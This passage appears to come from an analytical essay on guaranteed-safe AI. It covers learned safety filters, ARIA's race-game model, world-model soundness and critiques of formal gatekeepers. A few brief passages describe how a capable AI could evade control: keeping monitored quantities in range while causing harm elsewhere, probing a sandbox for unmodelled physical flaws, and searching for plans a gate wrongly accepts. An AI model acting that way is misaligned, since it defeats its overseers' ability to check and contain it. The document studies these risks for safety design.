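In the steering test, the filter with the separate encoder used another classifier, which refuses 19% of safe actions. This filter prevented most collisions, and the planner still reached as many goals as it did with no filter. When the filter used the planner's own encoder, the planner reached little more than half as many. The refusal rate is an imperfect measure of how much a filter hinders the planner, because it also matters which actions the filter refuses. In a set of random actions, the filter that had the true positions (last row) refused 26% of the safe ones, yet it hardly hindered the planner.

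Poor perception also made the filter less safe against hazards that the block caused. With the planner's encoder, the filter met the 2% target overall but let through 15% of these hazards, because its input contained almost no trace of the block. With the separate encoder, it let through 3%.

These results come from one simulated maze, and the goal figures come from only 109 runs. The 2% limit is also much weaker than a Simplex proof. The limit applies to hazards drawn from the random actions in the data, and Mootz and colleagues have not yet extended it to actions a planner chooses.

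### ARIA's race game

A cautious envelope may benefit society on balance, but a developer who uses one may still lose to a competitor who doesn't. Dalrymple addressed this problem in the first thesis of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, arguing that countries or companies could rationally agree to use powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. The restriction would have to last less than 15 years, and safeguarded AI would have to provide more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value during that time.

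The appendix to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) derives this from a two-player game in which each player chooses safeguarded or unconstrained AI. If there is no accident, winning the race with unconstrained AI is worth 1 and losing to such a winner is worth 0.1. An accident is worth 0 to both players. The probability of an accident is 50% with unconstrained AI and 0.6% with safeguarded AI. A player who uses safeguards against an opponent without them wins 5% of the time.

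Safeguards reduce the value of AI only for the first T years. Over all time, the share of value that remains is

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

where α₀ is the share available during the restricted period and γ discounts each later year by 5.33%, the US federal funds rate at the time. (This α has nothing to do with the error rate of a gate.) ARIA hoped for T = 10 years and α₀ of about 17%, which gives α = 0.66 and these payoffs for the player who chooses the row:

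| | Other player uses safeguards | Other player does not |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Unconstrained | 0.51 | 0.28 |

For example, if neither uses safeguards, each has an even chance of winning and an even chance of an accident, so each one's expected payoff is 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.28.

The value of α determines which of three well-known games the players are in:

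- Below about 0.28, the game is a deadlock. Both players prefer a race to joint restraint.
- Between 0.28 and 0.505, it is a prisoner's dilemma. Joint restraint is better for both, but each gains by breaking the agreement.
- Above 0.505, it is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together. Restraint is the best choice for a player who expects the other to show it too.

ARIA put the general perception in 2024 at 30 years and 3%, which is a deadlock. It hoped a successful programme would change this to 13 years and 6%, just inside the stag hunt.

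The thesis's two thresholds are slightly too generous when combined. At exactly 5% and 15 years, α is only 0.486. With 5% of the value, the restricted period can last at most 14.2 years, and a period of 15 years requires 8.6%. The 5% extends the maximum period by only about a year, since cooperation would still be rational for up to 13.1 years if safeguarded AI had no economic value until the restrictions ended. The length of the restricted period matters more than the earnings during it because most of the value in the model comes after the restrictions end.

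### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The model's answer changes enormously with two of its inputs. The table holds α₀ at 5% and changes one of them at a time:

| Assumption | Longest restricted period for which cooperation is rational |
|---|---|
| As in the thesis | 14.2 years |
| Accident probability of 10% with unconstrained AI | 1.9 years |
| Accident probability of 5% | 10 months |
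| Discount rate of 1% a year | 74 years |
| Discount rate of 15% a year | 5.3 years |

The thesis describes 50% as the "minimally confident" estimate of the accident probability, but players act on their own estimates. A government that believes the risk is 10% has little reason to wait, however cheap the safeguards are. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a similar game, in which a very low risk of catastrophe can produce a deadlock if the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing.

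Even in a stag hunt, a race is still an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to race does better by racing too. With the payoffs above, a player should choose safeguards only if the chance that the other will do so is more than about 57%. At 13 years and 6%, the perception that ARIA hoped to create, that threshold is 87%. Reaching the stag hunt therefore isn't enough without a way to verify that the other side is keeping to the agreement.

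Dalrymple no longer thinks such an agreement is feasible, because China has a credible project to overcome its dependence on foreign chip-making machines and most players now think AI is less risky than they did in 2024. Dalrymple gave these reasons in a July 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. Dalrymple's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe had fallen below 5%. That estimate is not quite the same as the model's accident probability, but if the accident probability were 5%, a player in the model would cooperate for only about ten months. Agreements to restrict misuse still seemed feasible to Dalrymple, because both sides could continue to race.

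In the same interview, Dalrymple guessed that 5–12% of GDP comes from tasks for which people could write a specification that only one answer satisfies. Limiting a boxed AI to such tasks is the strictest way to use it. His estimate isn't directly comparable to the 5% threshold, which is a share of what unconstrained AI could earn, and that might be much more than today's GDP.

### Can the cost of a world model be shared?

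Hatfield-Dodds objects more directly in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that explicit, verified software can't compete as a substitute for general AI where machine learning is strongest. This is a strong argument against replacing neural networks with code, but a weaker one against a gate, which can let a neural network choose actions and block only some of them. In the maze, the planner reached as many goals with a well-informed filter as without one.

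A gate needs a world model and a specification, and these are expensive. Dalrymple imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing a formal description of the science behind critical infrastructure. Supporters can reply that many AI systems could use the same description. Suppose a world model of an electricity grid costs £100 million to build and audit, and checking each AI system against it costs £1 million. A single system would cost £101 million, but fifty systems sharing the model would cost £3 million each. Sharing works especially well when the envelope's guarantee does not depend on the generator, because next year's AI model can use the same gate.

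The reply is sound but incomplete, because sharing a model reduces the effort of building it but not the performance lost to refusals. If fifty kinds of vehicle share a world model in which brakes achieve only 3 m/s², all fifty brake too early on a dry road. Reuse also requires trust between organisations. In the programme's second thesis, Ammann lists this as an open challenge, because someone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question.

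Settling the dispute requires an experiment. ARIA had planned one that would compare a verified learned controller with uncertified ones in simulation, but it stopped selecting a machine-learning team in 2025. The maze results suggest the answer will depend heavily on how much the gate can observe.

### When operators loosen the envelope

People who find a safeguard too strict often change it. In August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill on its approach to Guam, and 228 people died. The Federal Aviation Administration had a system there to warn air traffic controllers when an aircraft was too low, but had restricted its coverage to reduce nuisance warnings. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed this restriction as a contributing factor.

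The Board found something similar after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking while its own software was in control. That software also waited one second after detecting an emergency before braking, because its developers were concerned about false alarms.

A proof doesn't protect against such changes. Suppose a fleet operator raises the assumed braking deceleration from 3 to 5 m/s² to reduce unnecessary braking. The induction is still valid, and the vehicles perform better on dry roads. But on a road that allows only 3 m/s², a vehicle that begins to brake 43.2 m from an obstacle hits it at about 12 m/s (43 km/h). A verified kernel can stop the neural network from changing the threshold, but it can't stop an authorised administrator, so the trusted computing base includes both the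 threshold and everyone with permission to edit it.

A stricter envelope can therefore be less safe in practice. Suppose one trip in a hundred includes a road too slippery for the 5 m/s² assumption. An envelope based on that assumption gives a valid guarantee on 99% of trips. One based on 3 m/s² would cover them all, but if it annoys drivers so much that they switch it off on 5% of trips, it covers only 95%. Designers have to account for this behaviour when they choose the margin, as the Air Force did when it adjusted the F-16's ground-collision system to reduce nuisance activations.

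Learned filters are particularly easy to loosen because their strictness is a single number. *AnySafe* (2025) presents this as a useful feature. When its robot sweeps objects across a surface, a stricter setting keeps them further from the forbidden region. In the maze, with the planner's encoder, raising the share of hazards let through from 2% to 10% would cut refusals of safe actions from 30% to about 10%, but it would also let through five times as many hazards. Mootz and colleagues also report results that point to a better option, which is to use a separate safety encoder. With that encoder, a filter set to let through only 0.2% of hazards refuses 28% of safe actions, slightly fewer than the planner's encoder refuses at 2%.

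## Whether the gatekeeper moves the unverified part into the world model

A well-chosen margin doesn't help if the world model behind the gate leaves out the hazard. Some critics of guaranteed-safe AI think this defeats the whole idea. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal has not solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on direct threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

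Andrew Dickson made a similar case in 2024, using the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. In the passage Ammann quotes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dickson points out that engineers had verified only the design of the onboard software, not the physical landing, and that a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have stopped the software from working.

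The charge can be set out as an argument:

1. A gatekeeper's guarantee holds only relative to a world model and a safety specification.
2. In an open environment these are large, and AI systems write part of them.
3. Nothing proves that they match reality.
4. The unverified core of the system has therefore moved, and it has not shrunk.

Ammann accepts the opening premise that the guarantees are about a model and that no model represents the world perfectly. The proofs about seL4 and the braking vehicle are also about imperfect models.

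### A model can be sound without being exact

Ammann's reply to the worry about open environments is that a gate doesn't need an exact model. It needs only a sound overapproximation, as the Simplex proof does. For every state and action,

what the real system might do ⊆ what the model allows

If everything the model allows is safe, then everything the real system does is safe too. Ammann gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50. This limit can be correct without predicting the exact temperature, and it is enough if the equipment is safe at any temperature below 50.

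Computer scientists call a model nondeterministic when it lists what people might do without assigning a probability to each option, as in the earlier pedestrian example. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) uses the example of the car in front, because it is hard to predict what that car will do and when.

Suppose the braking vehicle follows another car, with both driving at 20 m/s. In the model, the car in front can do anything from accelerating to braking at 8 m/s², so in the worst case it stops within 25 m. The vehicle behind travels 2 m in one control period and then needs 40 m to stop. A gap of just over 17 m is therefore enough whatever the driver in front does, without a model of how that driver makes decisions.

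But if the car in front crashes into a stationary lorry, it stops almost at once, and the vehicle 17 m behind hits it at nearly 16 m/s (57 km/h). A sound model must allow for this, which raises the required gap to 42 m. Calculations within the original model could not have revealed the mistake, because that model does not include lorries.

A proof can only relate one model to another, so it cannot by itself show that a model is sound with respect to the real system. Engineers can prove that a simple model overapproximates a detailed one, and perhaps even that the detailed one overapproximates the known laws of physics. Whether those laws describe the real system still depends on measurement. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from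 physics.

A model can also be useful without being sound. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the team approximated with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but Ammann notes that the approximation has no certified error bound. That is fine for table tennis, where a bad prediction loses a point, but a bad prediction may be unacceptable for a gate that decides on irreversible actions.

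Dalrymple and colleagues have another reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a gatekeeper has to be right about every plan it admits. Even if an AI system has an accurate model in its weights, people may not be able to read it.

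### When AI writes the world model

Recent experiments support the worry about AI authorship. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models turn written descriptions into formal models with players, states, actions and probabilities. The researchers wrote their own reference models for nine simple games. All 135 AI-written models of these games passed an automatic checklist of expected content, and 134 passed a strict check that they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. In one game, Claude Opus 5 added bids that the description had ruled out.

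People can often formalise a situation in several reasonable ways, so a mismatch isn't always a mistake. The language models also wrote the game models with reasoning mode off, so they might do better with it on.

For a gate, the kind of mistakes they made matters more. In the games they mostly added things, while in open-ended situations four of the five mostly left things out. If a model includes extra possibilities for what other people or the weather might do, the gate only becomes more conservative, but if the model omits one, the guarantee can be false. Adding options for the fallback, such as an escape route that doesn't exist, is also dangerous.

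Comparing a model with sampled data catches common omissions but not rare ones. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a board game with a tiebreak rule that decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. An AI-written model without this rule could reproduce every move in a sample of random games. A planner using a model with the same omission won 40% of its games against a planner with the full rules, compared with about 50% expected in an even match.

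If a rule comes up in a random game with probability r, the chance that N independent games all miss it is

(1 − r)ᴺ

If the rule comes up in 2.5% of games (r = 0.025), a sample of 100 games has an 8% chance of missing it. If it comes up in one game in 10,000, even a sample of 1,000 games has a 90% chance of missing it.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, found the same problem in simulated physical systems. In one, a cart could earn a large reward on the far side of a wall, but the model left out the wall, and the planner drove the cart into it in every run. When the sampled data included collisions, GPT-5 models worked out the missing rule for simple one-dimensional barriers in 105 of 111 attempts. For a two-dimensional region, they failed in all 156 attempts, even though the data included contacts with it.

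Planning makes such omissions worse, because a planner looks for the best outcome in the model, and a missing wall makes a route look better than it is. A generator that searches for plans a gate will accept has the same tendency, even without bad intent. One remedy is to test the model in the situations a competent planner would reach. In a game that Aguilar Martín built with a planted error, 2,000 random games missed the error, but replacing one of them with a game by a trusted planner exposed it. This check requires a planner that people already trust, which may not exist for a new domain.

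AI-written models have advantages when they are readable code. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in three small simulated worlds, checked programs predicted all 24 test runs exactly over 20 steps. A language model that predicted one step at a time got none of the runs entirely right, because its errors accumulated. Yet Schwoebel and colleagues write that such a program moves the gap between model and reality more than it removes it. The remaining errors are in the specification and in perception, the step that turns observations into the model's variables. They also use "verified" to mean only that a program obeys the declared rules and passes some tests. When a weak language model wrote the programs, the check accepted all of them, although none was correct in every branch.

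### Comparing the model with reality

No proof can establish that a model is sound, so engineers have to compare it with the world. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes this step as validation, which uses experiments to test whether the conditions assumed in a proof hold in the real system.

Some of this testing can continue while the system runs. Platzer describes ModelPlex, a method that derives a monitor from a verified model and proves the monitor correct. As long as the measurements and control decisions fit the model, the safety proof carries over to the real system. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) adds that the monitor detects a violation at the earliest possible moment, when the fallback could still recover in the model. But a violation means the model is wrong, so a recovery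 calculated from the same model may be wrong too. This is a good reason to base the fallback on a simpler model with fewer assumptions, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

Even a perfect monitor can raise the alarm too late. For example, on a wet road the vehicle's brakes slow it less than the model assumes, and no measurement contradicts the model until the vehicle brakes. The monitor then detects the discrepancy immediately, but the fallback is already braking as hard as it can, so the vehicle can still hit the obstacle. Assumptions about the fallback are especially likely to go untested until the fallback is needed. Engineers can reduce this risk by testing the fallback regularly in harmless conditions.

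Rare events are hard to rule out by observation. If a fleet drives for 10,000 hours and no car in front stops dead, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that this happens less than about once every 3,300 hours. A monitor also can't check a quantity that no sensor measures, and a capable AI system might learn to keep the measured quantities in range while it does harm elsewhere.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes learned world models that keep track of where they are reliable. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut that it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the route is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data. This would stop the robot before it met a forklift, rather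 than raising an alarm afterwards.

The proposal is a research agenda rather than a working system. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of a learned model's error tend to be overcautious and often assume that the robot will keep visiting the same kinds of places. Delgrange also suggests having language models write new world models as programs when the surroundings change, and having a verifier return counterexamples. This helps with inconsistent programs, but a program that consistently omits the forklifts would pass until the robot had observed one.

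People can also audit the model, and Ammann wants AI tools to help them by finding surprising consequences and counterexamples. This should work better for false statements than for missing ones, because if the model omits a wall, an auditor has no line of code to question.

By May 2026, ARIA openly accepted that the trusted part moves. Ammann writes in the Safeguarded AI programme's thesis that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds tools that show auditors hidden assumptions and edge cases. The thesis also lists as an open question how much AI can help people with this work, which depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. "Concentrates" suggests that the trusted part also gets smaller, which the critics deny.

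### Every safety method makes assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues reply, as does Ammann, that any method for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing, for example, assumes that the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. This is true, but it shows only that gatekeepers are in the same position as the alternatives. Threat modelling, which Hatfield-Dodds prefers, can also make its assumptions explicit, and it takes much less work.

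A proof adds a check that the stated assumptions are enough. Platzer gives the example of a bouncing ball released at height H. The claim that the ball will always stay between the floor and H is false as a formal statement unless it requires the ball to start at rest, gravity to pull downward, and the floor to return the ball no faster than it arrived. These conditions are easy to overlook because the claim seems obvious, but anyone who tries to prove it has to find them. NASA's proofs about drones uncovered missing design requirements in the same way.

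A proof is therefore most useful when the basic facts are well known and the reasoning from them to safety is long and easy to get wrong. If the facts are in doubt, as with the effects of a new organism, the money is better spent on experiments and threat modelling.

### The defence cases moved trust too

HACMS moved trust from a quadcopter's software to its processor and devices. The F-16's ground-collision system relies on a terrain map, satellite positioning and a model of how the aircraft flies. Engineers had decades of measurements of these things, and installing a new autopilot doesn't change an aircraft's aerodynamics.

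Models can become accurate enough to justify this kind of trust. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory eventually reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers presumably learned a good deal from the bridges that fell, but designers of a gate for irreversible actions can't count on learning from its failures.

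So the critics' premises are largely right, but their conclusion doesn't follow. Moving the unverified part is worthwhile if it ends up somewhere better. The new trusted part should meet five tests:

- It is smaller than the AI system whose behaviour people would otherwise have to trust.
- It changes more slowly, so that evidence about it stays valid. Developers may replace an AI model every few months, while a transformer in a substation can stay the same for decades.
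- People can inspect it and understand what it leaves out.
- Engineers can test it on its own, without running the AI system.
- It doesn't adapt in ways that defeat the check.

Adaptation is the most serious failure because it can make all earlier evidence worthless, and it doesn't require malice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, so a million safe miles from the early years might be weak evidence of safety later. A world model fitted to those years would be wrong for the same reason.

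### Four applications of the tests

The table applies the tests to four systems. Two of them have more than one row each because the answer depends on which part of the world, or which kind of gate, people have to trust.

| System | What people trust instead of the AI | Smaller? | Slower to change? | Open to inspection? | Testable alone? | Free of adaptation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software sandbox | Processor description and permission rules | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
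| Power grid: equipment | Equations for lines and generators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power grid: demand | Limits on what customers will do | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| DNA screening: approved list | The list and the board that maintains it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| DNA screening: proof of harmlessness | A model of human biology | No | Yes | No | Partly | No, since viruses evolve |
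| General assistant | A model of its readers and a definition of harm | No | No | No | No | No |

The software sandbox is the clearest gain. People have to trust documents that run to thousands of lines, rather than an AI model with billions of learned numbers. Engineers can run test programs on a processor for as long as they like and compare the results with its description. A capable AI inside the sandbox may look for physical flaws that the description omits, but the processor doesn't change in response. Once engineers find such a flaw, they can add it to the description and redesign the sandbox around it.

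A world model of a power grid depends heavily on how customers behave. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using strong models for engineered parts and weaker ones for social behaviour. The equipment suits strong models because engineers can measure each line and generator separately. Demand is also predictable when many people act independently. Suppose each of a million households has a 5% chance of running a 2 kW kettle at a given moment. The average load is 100 MW, and the actual load will almost never differ from it by more than 3 MW.

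However, when a popular broadcast ends and everyone switches on a kettle at once, the load is 2,000 MW. The equations for the grid are still correct, but the assumption that people act independently is false. A smartphone app that tells every household when electricity is cheap could have the same effect, and companies that trade electricity might learn to exploit the gatekeeper's rules. Ammann accepts that the approach is less suited to problems where individuals' actions don't average out. A grid gatekeeper should therefore assume very little about demand, or control the load directly by limiting how much can switch on at once.

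The critics are right about the most ambitious proposal for DNA screening but wrong about a more modest one. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro described a future in which DNA synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety". Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean a proof that a sequence is safe for humans and replied that it would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and the proof would also have to cover quantum chemistry. With that kind of gate, the trusted part would be a model of human biology that nobody can write.

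Omohundro's list of approved sequences is much better because it moves trust to parts that people can check. The machine only compares sequences, and engineers can test that comparison. The biosafety board could still make mistakes or give in to pressure, but other experts can review its decisions.

Ammann's test for whether a virus can enter human cells falls between the two. It needs to model only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius for each pair of proteins, and laboratories could check many of its predictions. But a person or an AI system designing sequences to pass the test would tend to find the ones where the model is wrong, much as Aguilar Martín's planner ended up at the missing wall. A virus that passes might also evolve the ability to enter human cells later. The test would be more useful as an extra check on sequences a board is considering than as the only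 check.

A general assistant fails every test. Like the chatbot discussed earlier, it would need a gate that models its readers, whose reactions change with the news, with fashion and with the assistant's own answers. Some users will also try to get harmful answers past the gate. The safety specification is no easier to write. Young (2025) argues from information theory in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" must be incomplete, and proposes physically enforced limits that don't depend on the software.

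Here the critics are fully right that the unverified part has moved from a neural network to a model of society that is at least as hard to check. Designers can still put the assistant in a sandbox and prove which files it can read and which programs it can run, as long as they don't present this as a proof that its advice is harmless.
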